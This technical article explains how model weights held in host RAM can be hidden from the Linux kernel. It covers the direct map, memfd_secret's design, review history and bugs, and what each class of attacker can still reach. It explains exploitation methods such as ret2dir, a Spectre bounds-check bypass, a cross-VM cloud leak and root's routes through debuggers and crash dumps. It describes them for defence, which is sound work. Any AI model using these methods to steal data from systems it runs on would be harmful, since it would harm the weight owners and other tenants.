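# Hiding model weights in host memory from the Linux kernel: memfd_secret, direct-map removal and address-space isolation

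## Why the kernel can read weights held in host memory

The Linux kernel is the part of the operating system that runs with full hardware privileges and serves every program on the machine. It can normally access all of the machine's memory. This is a risk for anyone running a large AI model who wants to stop others from copying its weights, the numbers the model learned in training. Weights are loaded from disk into the memory of a GPU, the processor that does the model's arithmetic. They usually pass through host memory, the ordinary RAM attached to the main processor, in readable form. While they are there, a flaw in the kernel may be enough to let an unauthorized program read them.

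Kernel developers have built or proposed three ways to limit this access, all of which change page tables. The memfd_secret system call gives a program memory that is missing from the kernel's general mapping of RAM. A series of patches would do much the same for the memory of virtual machines. Address-space isolation would run most kernel code with sensitive memory unmapped.

### One page, two addresses

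A program uses virtual addresses for its data, and the processor converts each one into a physical address, a location in RAM, before the access goes ahead. It does this using fixed-size blocks of memory called pages, usually 4 KB each. Page tables record which physical page a virtual address refers to and who may use it. The Linux kernel documentation's *Page Tables* describes them as a tree of up to five levels. An entry in an upper table points to a table below, and an entry in the lowest table holds a physical page number and permission bits. An upper entry can also point directly to a 2 MB or 1 GB block of memory, in which case the processor skips the remaining levels.

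Walking the page-table tree on every access would be slow, so the processor keeps recent translations in a small cache called the translation lookaside buffer (TLB). When the kernel deletes a page-table entry to hide a page, the old translation can survive in the TLB and leave the page readable. The kernel has to clear the stale translation, which is called a TLB flush, and on a machine with many cores it may have to do so on every core.

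Each process has its own page tables, so the same virtual address can lead to different pages in different processes. All processes share the kernel's part of the address space. On 64-bit x86 machines with four-level page tables, each process has about 128 TB of private addresses, and the kernel's part includes the direct map, a 64 TB range that maps all physical memory in order (Linux kernel documentation, *Memory Management*). Permission bits keep programs out of the direct map, but code running in kernel mode can access it freely.

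Suppose a program holds part of a weight file at virtual address 0x7F3A5C000000, and the data occupies physical page number 0x12345. A page is 4,096 bytes, or 0x1000 in hexadecimal, so this one begins at physical address 0x12345000. The direct map starts at 0xFFFF888000000000 in the standard layout, and the kernel finds the page there by addition:

0xFFFF888000000000 + 0x12345000 = 0xFFFF888012345000

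The same 4,096 bytes now have two addresses, one in the program's address space and one in the kernel's direct map. The kernel can use the second to read whatever the program writes at the first, without any copying. Kernels built with memory randomisation shift the start of the direct map at boot, so an attacker must first learn where it begins. Adding the page's physical address to that start then gives the second address, as before.

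The kernel keeps every page in the direct map for speed. *ret2dir* (Kemerlis, Polychronakis and Keromytis, 2014), a paper on attacks through the direct map, points out that the kernel can allocate memory for its own use without editing page tables or flushing TLBs, because every page already has a kernel address. The map also includes the pages of ordinary programs, although the kernel has little use for those addresses while the programs are running. Keeping them there lets the kernel reuse a page as soon as a program frees it.

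### Where the weights sit

A typical loader leaves readable weights in four places, in this order:

1. The page cache, host memory in which the kernel keeps the contents of files. An ordinary read from disk fills it first.
2. The process's own buffer, into which the kernel copies the data from the page cache. A program that maps the file into its address space skips this copy and uses the page cache's pages directly.
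3. A pinned staging buffer, which holds a portion of the weights briefly, at a fixed place in RAM, so that the GPU can fetch it.
4. GPU memory, where the weights stay while the model runs.

The page cache, the process buffer and the staging buffer are all in host RAM, and the direct map covers all three by default. These copies can remain after they are needed. For example, the kernel tends to keep file contents in the page cache until something else needs the space, so a model that finished loading an hour ago may still have a full copy there. Hiding the process's buffer does not hide that copy. Memory on a separate GPU card is not part of host RAM, so the direct map does not cover it, and the processor reaches it through the GPU's driver.

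The staging buffer has to be pinned because the kernel can otherwise move a process's pages within RAM or out to disk. The kernel updates the page tables when it does this, so the process's addresses still work, but a device in the middle of a transfer would keep using the old location. To pin pages, the kernel's get_user_pages family of functions looks up the physical pages behind a range of a process's addresses and raises a count on each, which holds the page in place. The Linux kernel documentation's *pin_user_pages() and related calls* separates short-term pins, for reading a file from disk straight into a process's buffer, from long-term ones, for network cards that access memory directly over a long period. Pinning also matters for secrecy, because once kernel code knows the physical page, it can compute the direct-map address and read the contents there. User-access functions such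 as copy_from_user instead read a process's memory through the process's own mappings.

The transfer uses direct memory access (DMA), in which the device reads or writes host memory without going through the processor's page tables. *Dynamic DMA mapping Guide*, by Miller, Henderson and Jelinek, describes three kinds of address for a buffer. The driver, the kernel code in charge of the device, uses a virtual address X, which the page tables translate to a physical address Y. The device cannot use X, so the driver asks the kernel for a third address, Z, and tells the device to fetch from there. Removing a page from the direct map therefore does not, on its own, stop a device from accessing that page if the device has a working address for it.

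On a simple machine, the device address Z and the physical address Y can be the same number, and the device can then access any physical address it can express. Many machines have an IOMMU in between, which uses its own tables to translate device addresses into physical ones. If the kernel enforces its use, a device cannot reach memory through an address that has no entry in those tables. Miller and colleagues tell driver writers to map a buffer only while a transfer needs it and to unmap it afterwards. Drivers can also declare the direction of a transfer, which some platforms use to block unwanted writes. Blocking writes does little to protect the weights from theft, because a GPU has to read them to load them, and a thief needs only read access.

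### Why the direct map is a target

The direct map is convenient because it lets the kernel reach all of memory, but *More efficient removal of pages from the direct map* (Corbet, 2026) observes that this also makes all of memory a target. The simplest case is a kernel read bug. For example, a system call might return a few bytes from a kernel table, at a position the caller chooses. If its code fails to check the position, the caller can give one far outside the table and read whatever is there. With a direct map, that includes the memory of every other process. Many real bugs expose less, perhaps a few bytes past the end of a buffer, but a bug that lets the caller choose the address is enough on its own to read the weights.

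The 2014 work instead used the direct map to put data where the kernel would use it. Until then, a common way to exploit a kernel bug was to overwrite a kernel pointer so that it led to code or data in the attacker's own process. Processor makers had responded with features such as SMEP and SMAP, which stop kernel-mode code from executing or accessing pages at user addresses. Kemerlis and colleagues bypassed both by using the page's address in the direct map. In their 32-bit example, the attacker prepares a page at 0xBEEF000, which occupies physical page 0x770. The direct map on that machine begins at 0xC0000000, so the same bytes are also at 0xC0770000. The attacker aims the corrupted pointer there, and SMAP does not block the access because 0xC0770000 is a kernel address.

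Finding the physical page number was easy at the time because Linux let any process look up the physical page numbers of its own memory. If an administrator had blocked this, the attacker could fill RAM with copies of the prepared page and guess. A single guess succeeded about two-thirds of the time on a machine with 1 GB of RAM, and 96% of the time with 16 GB. The team converted eight published exploits to the new method, and all of them got past the protections that had stopped the originals.

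Linux no longer gives page numbers to unprivileged processes, and it can randomise the start of the direct map. But the second address still exists, and it can be used to read data as well as plant it. The team's proposed defence, XPFO, removed a page from the direct map whenever the kernel gave it to a user process, then wiped it and put it back when the process released it. This slowed 13 benchmarks by between 0.18% and 2.91%. XPFO never entered the mainline kernel, and its designers acknowledged that it did not deal with data shared through the page cache or I/O buffers. That is a large gap for weights, which are loaded into the page cache first.

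Transient-execution attacks need no bug of the ordinary kind. A modern processor guesses which way a program will branch and runs ahead on the guess. If the guess turns out wrong, it discards the results, but traces remain in its caches. Take a piece of kernel code with a correct bounds check:

```
if (i < length) {
    x = A[i];
    y = B[4096 * x];
}
```

In the Linux kernel documentation the attack on such code is Spectre variant 1, or bounds check bypass. It runs as follows:

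1. The attacker calls the code many times with valid values of `i`, until the processor predicts that the check will pass.
2. The attacker makes sure that `B` is not in the cache, then supplies an `i` so large that `A[i]` falls on the direct-map address of a secret byte.
3. While the processor is still waiting for the value of `length`, it runs ahead and loads the byte. Say the byte is 42.
4. It then loads `B[172032]`, since 4,096 times 42 is 172,032. This brings one particular line of `B` into the cache.
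5. The check fails and the processor throws away `x` and `y`. The line of `B` stays in the cache.
6. The attacker times an access to each of the 256 places in `B` that a byte could have selected. The fast one is number 42.

The theft was possible because the kernel's page tables had an entry for the secret when the processor speculatively executed past the bounds check. The check worked as written, and the kernel never returned the byte to anyone. Removing the page from the kernel's page tables and flushing the TLB leaves the load in step 3 without an address translation.

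*Rain* (2026), by Hertogh, Quakkelaar and colleagues, tested this on commercial clouds. The attack used kernel code that has the first load but lacks the second, a very common pattern that is harmless by itself. From a rented virtual machine, it made the host kernel speculatively load a byte through the direct map, which put the byte in the core's innermost cache. A second thread on the same core then extracted it with L1TF, a 2018 flaw in older Intel processors that exposes that cache's contents. On Google's cloud, the attack recovered a web server's private key from a neighbouring virtual machine in 25 of 28 runs, after 14.2 hours on average. On Amazon's, it recovered host data but none from other virtual machines, because Amazon had already unmapped guest memory from the host kernel.

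The leak ran at about one byte a second. At that rate, leaking 100 GB of weights would take more than 3,000 years, so a more realistic target is something short, such as a key that decrypts the weight file. The leak could be faster, because the kernel code that Hertogh and colleagues relied on was unavailable 99.9% of the time on a mostly idle machine, and other kernel code might work better for an attacker. Even at a thousand times the speed, leaking the whole file would take about three years.

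### Five attackers

How much hidden memory helps depends on what the attacker can already do.

- An unprivileged process exploiting a kernel read bug. It has an ordinary account on the machine and can make the kernel read an address of its choice and return what it finds. The direct map is its way to other processes' memory.
- A process or virtual machine mounting a transient-execution attack. It runs its own code on the same hardware as the victim. In the cloud version the attacker has full control inside a rented virtual machine and no access to the host, which has the usual mitigations in place.
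- An administrator with root, the all-powerful account on the host. Root can normally open the weight file on disk, attach a debugger to the process that loads it, or replace that program with another. On many systems root can also load new code into the kernel.
- An attacker running code in the kernel. This attacker can edit page tables, and so can put back a mapping that the kernel had removed. Hidden pages cost such an attacker extra work, but they are not out of reach.
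- A malicious device, or an honest one running compromised firmware. It reads host memory by DMA, so the processor's page tables do not constrain it. Only the IOMMU can.

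## How memfd_secret takes pages away from the kernel

The memfd_secret system call, which gives a program memory outside the direct map, has been in Linux since version 5.14, released in 2021. Mike Rapoport, then a developer at IBM, wrote it mainly to protect cryptographic keys. A key takes up a few kilobytes at most, while a model's weights can be hundreds of gigabytes, and some of the call's rules are awkward at that size.

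### Getting secret memory

A program asks for secret memory much as it would ask for ordinary shared memory. It creates a file that exists only in RAM, sets the file's size and maps the file into its address space. Without error handling, a loader could do it like this:

```
fd = syscall(SYS_memfd_secret, O_CLOEXEC);
ftruncate(fd, size);
p = mmap(NULL, size, PROT_READ | PROT_WRITE, MAP_SHARED, fd, 0);

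read(weights_fd, p, size);     /* fill it through the mapping */
/* ... use the data ... */

explicit_bzero(p, size);       /* wipe it before giving it back */
munmap(p, size);
close(fd);
```

The GNU C library has no function for memfd_secret, so the program calls it through the general `syscall` function. The account below follows the Linux 6.19 source code (Rapoport, 2021). The Linux kernel's change log for that file, *kernel/linux.git/mm/secretmem.c, branch v7.1* (2026), lists only cleanups between Linux 6.19 and 7.1.

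The first line creates the file and returns a file descriptor, the number the program uses to refer to it. Any process that holds the descriptor can map the same memory. A child process inherits the descriptor, and the O_CLOEXEC flag closes it if the process runs a different program. The kernel accepts no other flag. The manual page, Arch Linux's *memfd_secret(2)*, instead lists FD_CLOEXEC, a different constant that the kernel rejects as invalid.

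The new file has a size of zero, and the program can set its size only once. Later attempts to grow or shrink it fail. A loader can work within this limit because it can look up the size of the weight file first.

The mapping has to be shared. With a private mapping, the kernel would give the program an ordinary copy of each page it wrote to, and that copy would be in the direct map. The kernel also refuses to make the mapping executable, and it checks the mapping's length against the process's limit on locked memory.

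At this point the program has addresses but no memory behind them. The first access to each page causes a page fault: the processor finds no page-table entry for the address and hands control to the kernel. Suppose the kernel then picks physical page 0x12345, the page from the earlier example. It does the following:

1. It checks that the address falls within the file's size and looks for a page already at that position in the file. If another process has touched the same position, the page exists and the kernel goes straight to step 6.
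2. It allocates one 4 KB page and fills it with zeros.
3. It marks the page's direct-map entry, at 0xFFFF888012345000, as invalid. If a single 2 MB or 1 GB entry covers that address, the kernel has to split it into smaller entries first.
4. It adds the page to the file, so that later faults at the same position will find it.
5. It flushes the TLB for that one direct-map address.
6. It enters the page in the process's page table, and the program carries on.

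Between steps 3 and 5, another core may still hold the old translation and be able to read the page. This is harmless because the page contains only zeros until the program can write to it, which happens after step 6.

Each fault handles one page, so a 1 GB buffer needs 262,144 faults, each with its own direct-map edit and TLB flush. Jackman (2026), in *[PATCH v2 22/22] mm/secretmem*, proposed having the kernel's page allocator supply pages that are already out of the direct map.

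### Giving it back

The kernel frees the pages once nothing refers to the file. Unmapping the memory is not enough if the descriptor is still open. The file cannot shrink, so a program cannot free part of it, and a loader needs several files to release its weights piece by piece.

For each page, the kernel restores the direct-map entry and then overwrites the contents with zeros. It has to work in that order because it writes the zeros through the direct map. The old contents are therefore briefly back in the direct map. The `explicit_bzero` line in the sketch prevents this exposure by wiping the buffer while it is still hidden. If the process crashes before reaching that line, the kernel still wipes the pages.

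Restoring an entry does not undo the split in step 3, so the direct map stays in smaller pieces. Yang (2026) proposed rejoining the pieces at this stage.

### Why the kernel refuses to pin secret pages

Removing a direct-map entry causes trouble for kernel code that pins a process's page and then reads it through the direct map. If a program passed a secret page to such code, the kernel would fault on the missing entry. Rick Edgecombe, a developer at Intel, raised this problem in September 2020 in reply to an early version of the patch (Rapoport, 2020). Rapoport thought the kernel recovered well from such faults, at least on x86. Edgecombe disagreed, because the kernel might be holding locks when it faulted and would have no way to determine whether to release them. He was fairly sure he had seen it deadlock as a result.

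Edgecombe suggested that get_user_pages should refuse secret pages altogether, and the merged code does so. The function looks up the mapping an address belongs to and returns EFAULT, the error for a bad address, if that mapping is secret memory. Roy (2026), in *[PATCH v3 03/26] mm*, would replace this special check with a general marker that virtual machines' memory could also carry.

The rule also protects the data, since several ways of reading another process's memory begin by pinning it. These include `process_vm_readv`, a system call that copies data out of another process, and `ptrace`, the interface debuggers use. Hildenbrand's *[PATCH v2 0/3] mm/secretmem* includes results from the kernel's own test program, in which both fail on secret memory. Calling `read` or `write` on the secret file's descriptor also fails, so data can get in and out only through the mapping.

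User-access functions such as `copy_from_user` still work because the process's own mapping is intact. Rapoport (2021) states this explicitly in *mm*, the patch that Linux merged. The manual page's warning that programs cannot pass pointers to secret memory to system calls is too broad. The `read` line in the sketch works because the kernel copies the weights from the page cache into the buffer with a user-access function. If the program had opened the weight file with O_DIRECT, which moves data straight from disk into the program's buffer, the kernel would have to pin the buffer, and the read would fail.

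The ban on pinning secret memory is the most awkward rule for anyone loading a model. The GPU driver has to pin the staging buffer, so a program cannot put that buffer in secret memory. Rapoport left room for a future flag that would let a program expose chosen secret memory to the kernel, but Linux 7.1 has no such flag.

### Locked memory and its limits

Linux already had two common ways to keep sensitive memory off the disk. The mlock system call keeps pages in RAM, so the kernel never writes them to swap, the disk space it uses when memory runs short. The madvise system call's MADV_DONTDUMP option leaves a region out of the core dump, the file in which the kernel can save a process's memory after a crash. Neither protection changes the direct map, so an attacker with a kernel read bug can still read a page locked with mlock. The kernel applies both protections to secret memory automatically.

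| Effect | mlock | MADV_DONTDUMP | memfd_secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps pages out of swap | Yes | No | Yes |
| Keeps pages out of the process's core dump | No | Yes | Yes |
| Removes pages from the direct map | No | No | Yes |
| Stops the kernel from pinning pages | No | No | Yes |
| Blocks hibernation | No | No | Yes |

Secret memory counts towards RLIMIT_MEMLOCK, the limit on how much memory a process may lock. The kernel checks the full length when the program maps the file, so a request that is too large fails with EAGAIN before the program has loaded anything. Recent kernels set the limit to 8 MB by default, which is plenty for keys. A weight loader needs an administrator to raise the limit or to grant it CAP_IPC_LOCK, which exempts it from the limit.

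The kernel cannot move secret pages within RAM either. It normally moves pages to create large free blocks, and it reserves some areas of memory for movable pages. Rapoport expected no real problem from this under the default limits, but large amounts of secret memory would need further work to coexist with those areas. Raising the limit enough to hold model weights goes beyond the case that Rapoport considered safe.

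Hibernation would save the contents of RAM, including any secrets, to disk, so the kernel blocks hibernation while a secret file is open. Even an empty file blocks it, because the kernel counts open secret files rather than pages. This is more of a nuisance on a laptop than on a server.

### When the call is unavailable

An administrator can switch the feature off at boot with `secretmem.enable=0`, and memfd_secret then returns ENOSYS, the error for a system call that does not exist. The manual page also spells the parameter `secretmem_enable`, but the version with the dot matches the source code. Root can read the setting on a running machine but has to reboot to change it.

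memfd_secret has been enabled by default since Linux 6.5. It was originally off because developers feared that splitting up the direct map would slow the kernel down. In May 2023, after developers had discussed the question at a conference, Rapoport (2023), in *[PATCH] mm/secretmem* judged the effect on the kernel's data accesses negligible and changed the default. Part of the case for the change was that the lock limit keeps any one process from splitting much of the map.

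The call also returns ENOSYS on machines where the kernel cannot edit its direct map one page at a time. Some arm64 systems, for example, can hide a 4 KB page only if the kernel built the direct map from 4 KB entries, because the architecture makes it hard to split a larger entry that is in use.

Until late 2024 the kernel did not check for this. Roy (2024), in *[PATCH] secretmem* found that on the affected systems the function meant to remove the page did nothing and reported success. A program could create the file, map it and fill it with data without any sign that every page was still exposed in the direct map. Earlier drafts of memfd_secret included a check, but a revision in early 2021 dropped it. Most arm64 systems were unaffected because the default configuration uses 4 KB entries.

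### From proposal to merge

Rapoport's first draft, in October 2019, proposed an mmap flag to create "exclusive" mappings, whose pages were present only in the owning process's page tables. By September 2020 the proposal had become a separate system call with two modes. The exclusive mode worked much as memfd_secret does today. The "uncached" mode also kept the data out of the processor's caches, which on some processors prevents speculative loads. This second mode was available only on x86, and Rapoport dropped it before the merge. The source code still contains the list of modes, but it is empty.

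In a February 2021 revision, Rapoport also dropped a pool of large pages from which the kernel would have supplied secret memory. The pool was meant to limit splitting of the direct map by taking whole large pages at a time. Michal Hocko, another memory-management developer, had asked for its removal. The same revision turned memfd_secret off by default.

In *mm*, the introduction to version 18 of the patches, Rapoport (2021) described a library that put keys from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, into secret memory without changes to the application. Rapoport expected many other uses to follow the same model. Andrew Morton, who maintains the kernel's memory-management code, was still struggling to see the feature's value in May 2021 and did not recall much enthusiasm from others. Morton pointed out that nobody would need the feature if the kernel had no bugs. Morton also thought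 it optimistic to expect protection from an attacker who could already run code in the kernel, and asked for a full description of the threats.

James Bottomley, who had worked on the feature with Rapoport, replied that most attackers manage to run only one or two fragments of the kernel's existing code, which is too little to rebuild a missing mapping. Bottomley also claimed that the memory would be completely secure against root. David Hildenbrand, a memory-management developer at Red Hat, answered with several ways root could still access it, such as deliberately crashing the machine and reading the memory dump.

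Kees Cook, who works on hardening the kernel, liked the feature but worried that malware could use secret memory to hide its code from investigators. Cook suggested forbidding executable mappings, and Rapoport added that restriction. The commit message also gained the list of threats that Morton had requested, in more modest terms than Bottomley's and with no promise of security against root. The patch was merged into Linux in July 2021.

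### Bugs since the merge

The arm64 bug left data exposed. The other bugs found in this code since 2021 cause errors and crashes, mostly because the kernel tries to use a missing direct-map entry.

One of them broke the rule against pinning. The fast version of get_user_pages walks the page tables without taking the usual locks. It does not look up the mapping, so it has to check the page itself to tell whether it is secret. To save time, the code first checked a flag that marks pages on one of the kernel's memory-management lists, and treated any page without it as ordinary. But the kernel adds pages to that list in batches, so a newly allocated secret page could lack the flag for a while. During that time the fast version would pin the page, and the kernel crashed when it later tried to read or write it through the direct map.

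Hildenbrand (2024), in *mm/secretmem*, fixed this in March 2024 by removing the flag check. Hildenbrand also extended the kernel's test program to cover vmsplice, a system call that passes a program's pages into a pipe. Before the fix, vmsplice succeeded on a fresh secret page but failed on one that had been in use for longer, which fits the explanation. After the fix, it failed on both. The bug, CVE-2024-35872, had existed since the original merge. Red Hat's *CVE-2024-35872 kernel* (2024) lists the fixed versions as 5.15.154, 6.1.85, 6.6.26, 6.8.5 and 6.9.

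Another bug was in the page-fault handling. If two threads touched the same new page of a secret file at once, each could allocate a page and remove it from the direct map, but only one could add its page to the file. The other had to undo its work, and it freed its page before restoring the page's direct-map entry. In between, the kernel could give the page to another task and then fault when it accessed the page through the direct map.

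Big Sleep, Google's AI system for finding security flaws, reported this bug on 30 October 2025. According to its report, *Oops in secretmem_fault()* (2025), an unprivileged program could use it to trigger an oops, an internal error that the kernel may or may not survive. The report rated the security impact as none. That seems right for secrecy, because the page had never held secret data, but an oops can still take down a server. Lance Yang posted a fix the next day, swapping the two operations, and it entered the kernel source in November.

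A third bug came from a change elsewhere in the kernel. To save on page-table entries, Linux sometimes merges 4 KB pages into a 2 MB page, which means copying their contents. Secret memory does not support this. It was not merged before only because the kernel required file mappings to be executable, and secret mappings never are. A commit from December 2023 dropped that requirement, which made secret files eligible in kernels built with an option for merging the pages of read-only files. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-23375* (2026), an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, this happened because the kernel does not record secret files as open for writing when it creates them, so it treats them as read-only.

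Red Hat's *CVE-2026-23375* warns that the bug can crash the kernel, but Tng (2026), in *Re*, a message to the kernel mailing list, described triggering it on Linux 6.12 without a crash. The copy failed, and the kernel reported a memory failure and recovered. The fix excludes secret files from merging.

The most recent bug affects only 32-bit kernels, where much of RAM is not permanently in the direct map. If the kernel picks a page from that RAM for secret memory, it finds no entry to remove, and the program crashes. Jackman (2026), in *[PATCH v2] mm/secretmem*, proposed a one-line fix in July 2026 and concluded from the code that the bug probably dates from the 2021 merge. Machines that serve large models run 64-bit kernels, so the bug does not affect them.

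## What secret memory stops and what it does not

Secret memory leaves a page with only one usable address, the one its owner uses. This stops attacks that need another address to already exist, but an attacker can still get the data by using the owner's address or creating a new one, and a few attacks need no address.

### A kernel read bug

Suppose the secret is again in physical page 0x12345, and an attacker uses a kernel read bug to try to read its direct-map address, 0xFFFF888012345000. The processor finds an invalid page-table entry for that address and raises a fault, so the attacker does not get the data. If the buggy code can handle the fault, the attacker gets an error. Otherwise, the kernel reports an oops and usually kills the attacker's process, or crashes the whole machine if it is set to panic on an oops.

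The attacker could try the owner's address instead, say 0x7F3A5C000000. But the kernel runs a system call on the page tables of the process that made it, so this address leads to the attacker's own memory or to nothing. Kees Cook argued similarly in the 2021 review of Rapoport's patches that the attack probably does not come from the process that owns the secret, so the attacker has to create new page-table entries or start a program that debugs the owner.

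The protection is weaker while the kernel is running on the owner's page tables. This happens during the owner's system calls and when an interrupt, such as one for an incoming network packet, arrives while the owner is running, since the kernel does not switch page tables to handle it. User-access functions still work at these times, so a bug in the kernel code running then could expose the secret if an attacker can point one of those functions at the right address. The attacker must also trigger the bug while the owner is running, which many bugs do not allow.

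Bug-free kernel code can also leave readable copies of secret data. When a program writes the data to a pipe or a network socket, the kernel copies it into its own buffer, which is in the direct map.

The missing entry also interferes with some legitimate reads. The kernel sometimes looks up a program file's build ID, an identifier stored inside the file, by reading the file's pages in the page cache. In *lib/buildid*, Chen (2025) proposed adding a fix from newer kernels to Linux 6.1. The fix makes this code return an error for secret files.

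### Other processes and core dumps

The ban on pinning blocks reads through `process_vm_readv`, `ptrace` and `/proc/PID/mem`, a file that gives access to the memory of the process numbered PID. But it does not stop a debugger from attaching. In Rapoport's `ptrace` test, a child process attaches to its parent, and only the read of the secret page fails.

An attached debugger can make the process run code that reads the secret through the process's own mapping. Cook demonstrated this by using gdb to make the test program print its own secret. A reader had raised the same possibility in LWN's *Comments on "Two address-space-isolation patches get closer"* (2020). Cook added that `process_vm_readv` requires the same permission as attaching a debugger, so an attacker who could otherwise have used that call needs little extra effort to use a debugger instead. The same permission also lets an attacker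 copy the owner's file descriptor with `pidfd_getfd` and map the secret file directly. A loader can prevent this by closing the descriptor after mapping the file.

The developers had shown gdb failing to read a secret in a demonstration at FOSDEM, a free-software conference, but Bottomley had already agreed that a debugger could still follow the process and take the secret from its registers as the process used it. Cook wondered whether a program could instead mark itself undumpable, as the encryption program GnuPG does. This setting stops other unprivileged processes from attaching, but not root. A weight loader should probably use both, since secret memory does little against an attacker who is allowed to debug the process.

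Core dumps omit secret pages but include the process's registers and ordinary memory, so any weights in a normal buffer can end up in the file.

### Images of the whole memory

Root can also read memory through special files such as /proc/kcore, which shows the running kernel's memory and reads it through kernel addresses. *memfd_secret() in 5.14* (Hildenbrand, 2021) lists this file among the easy routes that memfd_secret() closes.

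The device file /dev/mem gives access to physical memory. According to Bottomley, reading it like an ordinary file goes through the direct map, so it fails on secret pages. But Hildenbrand worried that mapping it would give the caller a new page-table entry for a physical page, with no reliable check on whether the page was secret. The build option CONFIG_STRICT_DEVMEM blocks access to ordinary RAM through /dev/mem, and many distributions enable it. Rapoport's patch does not require this option, and Bottomley did not think requiring it would add much.

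A crash dump of the whole machine can capture secret pages. Many servers run kdump, which keeps a second kernel ready in a reserved part of RAM. When the main kernel panics, it jumps to the second kernel, which saves the old memory to disk. The second kernel builds its own page tables, so it can read secret pages even though memfd_secret removed their entries from the first kernel's tables. Rapoport's code in Linux 6.19 wipes secret pages only when it frees them, and a panicking kernel does not free them before the jump.

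Götte (2026), in *CRASH_WIPE_SECRETS*, proposed wiping secrets after a crash, before the second kernel starts. Götte was building a device that has to erase its secrets when it detects tampering. He tested the wipe on a small ARM64 board by putting data in secret memory and in several of the kernel's key stores, crashing the machine and searching the dump. The search found no secrets with the wipe on but did find some with it off, which showed that the search could detect them.

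The wipe would be an optional build setting, off by default. It can fail if the panic interrupts a change to the list of secret files, because the code then has to skip those files. Götte (2026), in *kexec*, also excludes copies in registers, on the stack and in DMA buffers from the wipe. The exclusion of DMA buffers matters for weights because the staging buffer is one.

Kdump developers were wary of running more code in a kernel that has just crashed. Young (2026), in *CRASH_ZEROIZE*, pointed out that makedumpfile, the usual tool for writing the dump, can already remove secrets with a script. Baoquan He (2026), in *kexec*, wanted proof that any code added there was very important and that its proposer had tried everything else. The two sides then moved towards a different design, a table of memory regions for the second kernel to wipe or leave out of the dump. On 18 August 2026 Götte agreed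 to write it. For now, an administrator who relies on secret memory has to filter crash dumps or turn kdump off. Filtering protects only against people who obtain the finished dump, because root can change the filter.

Root can also start a new kernel with kexec, which skips the firmware and leaves most of RAM as it was. An orderly restart ends the owner's process first, so the old kernel wipes the secret pages as it frees them, but a forced restart skips this step. Hildenbrand noted that virtual machines also often keep their memory contents through a reboot. An attacker who controls the boot options could then start a kernel that uses only a small part of RAM and read the rest. Bottomley agreed that wiping secret pages at shutdown might be useful, but the 6.19 code does not do this.

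### Root, and code running in the kernel

Most of root's other options, such as debugging the owner or loading a kernel module, are ways to run code as the owner or as the kernel. Hildenbrand noted in the review that loading a module becomes harder, perhaps impossible, if the kernel accepts only signed modules.

Stopping root from reading secret memory therefore takes several other measures. One is lockdown, a kernel mode that many systems enable with secure boot. It blocks unsigned modules and replacement kernels, as well as access to /dev/mem. Bottomley considered full lockdown best practice on public systems whose users want secret memory. Lockdown does not stop root from debugging a process, but Yama, a Linux security module, can prevent debuggers from attaching to any process until the next reboot. Crash dumps also need attention. Even with these measures, Hildenbrand thought it might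 be hard to find every way root could reach the memory, and mentioned the kernel's built-in debugger, kdb, as a possible example.

Root often doesn't need to get around secret memory to read model weights, because it can open the weight file on disk. Root can also boot the machine with memfd_secret switched off. A loader that falls back to ordinary memory will then run without the protection, and its operator may not notice. It would be safer for the loader not to start.

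An attacker who fully controls the kernel, for example by loading a module as root, can restore the mapping. Bottomley argued that most attackers cannot do this. The argument concerned return-oriented programming (ROP), in which an attacker who has corrupted the kernel's stack chains together short pieces of existing kernel code, called gadgets. One gadget may be enough to read an ordinary page. Bottomley counted at least three for a secret page, because the attacker has to find the physical page, map it and then read it. Bottomley gave no data to show that most attackers cannot chain that many.

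Cook pointed out that an attacker with a bug that writes to a chosen kernel address needs no gadgets, because the attacker can change page tables directly without running any code in the kernel. Cook argued that page tables were more important to protect than users' secrets, and expected attackers to concentrate on them as other attacks were blocked. Bottomley replied that several people were working on the problem and that solving it would make secret memory more valuable. A read bug alone should not expose a secret page, but one combined with a good write bug probably can.

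### Leaks through the processor

Secret memory stops the Spectre attack described earlier, because the speculative load needs a direct-map entry. It would also have stopped the first step of the cloud attack by Hertogh and colleagues if the data had been in secret memory on the host. But the stolen key belonged to a program in another virtual machine. If that program had used memfd_secret, the virtual machine's kernel would have removed the page from its own direct map, but the host's direct map would still have covered it.

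Other attacks use the owner's mapping. The vulnerable code may be in the owner, such as a bounds check in a model server that handles requests from strangers, or in the kernel, running during one of the owner's system calls. The translation exists in both cases, so secret memory does not stop these attacks. Defenders have to fix the code or restrict the processor's speculation.

Some leaks do not depend on a mapping of the secret, because copies of data remain for a while in the core's caches, internal buffers and registers after the owner has used it. L1TF, which Hertogh and colleagues used for their second step, can expose data that the owner loaded in the normal way. Zenbleed, a 2023 flaw in AMD's Zen 2 processors, leaked the contents of vector registers, which programs commonly use to copy memory. A loader that copies weights with the processor may pass every byte of the model through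 these registers. Even the "uncached" mode that Rapoport dropped before the merge would not have protected data in registers.

The reviewers discussed this only briefly. Hildenbrand wondered whether secret memory helped against Spectre and similar flaws. Bottomley answered that it could for virtual machines but "not really" for ordinary programs' secrets, because the kernel's existing mitigations were much more effective. That slightly understates the benefit. Many of those mitigations work only where someone has found and fixed the vulnerable code, whereas removing memory from the direct map also protects it against vulnerable code that nobody has noticed. By August 2021 Hildenbrand listed processor bugs among the things that secret memory guards against. Bottomley's answer still seems right for leaks through the owner's mapping or from data already in the processor core.

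### The stated goals

When Andrew Morton asked which threats the feature addressed, Bottomley named three: programs that mishandle their own secrets, privilege escalation and ROP attacks. Cook objected to the wording because secret memory does not stop anyone from becoming root or using ROP, and at most makes the secret harder to extract afterwards. Bottomley replied that this was what he had meant.

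The manual page now makes narrower claims. The February 2026 version, from Arch Linux, lists protection against ROP, exposure to other processes and exploited kernel flaws. It does not claim that secret memory stops root, and it states that there is "no 100% guarantee" against access by the kernel.

The page's claim that a program cannot accidentally pass secret memory to the kernel for transmission is still too strong. It is true of transfers that pin the memory, but an ordinary write to a network socket goes through a user-access function and succeeds. Secret memory will not prevent a leak if a server has a bug that sends clients the wrong part of its memory, as OpenSSL's Heartbleed bug did in 2014.

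There is little practical experience to test these arguments against. In August 2026 Götte was "aware nobody is really using secretmem". Hildenbrand asked whether Götte planned to use it, and Götte did plan to.

The table below shows the results for secret memory alone, except where a row mentions other protections.

| Attacker | Can it read the secret page? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Unprivileged process with a kernel read bug | No | The direct map has no entry for the page |
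| The same attacker, if the bug runs on the owner's page tables | Possibly | User-access functions still work |
| Process using `process_vm_readv`, `ptrace` reads or /proc/PID/mem | No | The kernel refuses to pin the page |
| Process with permission to debug the owner | Yes | It can make the owner run code |
| Someone who obtains the owner's core dump | No | The dump omits the page, though it may contain other copies |
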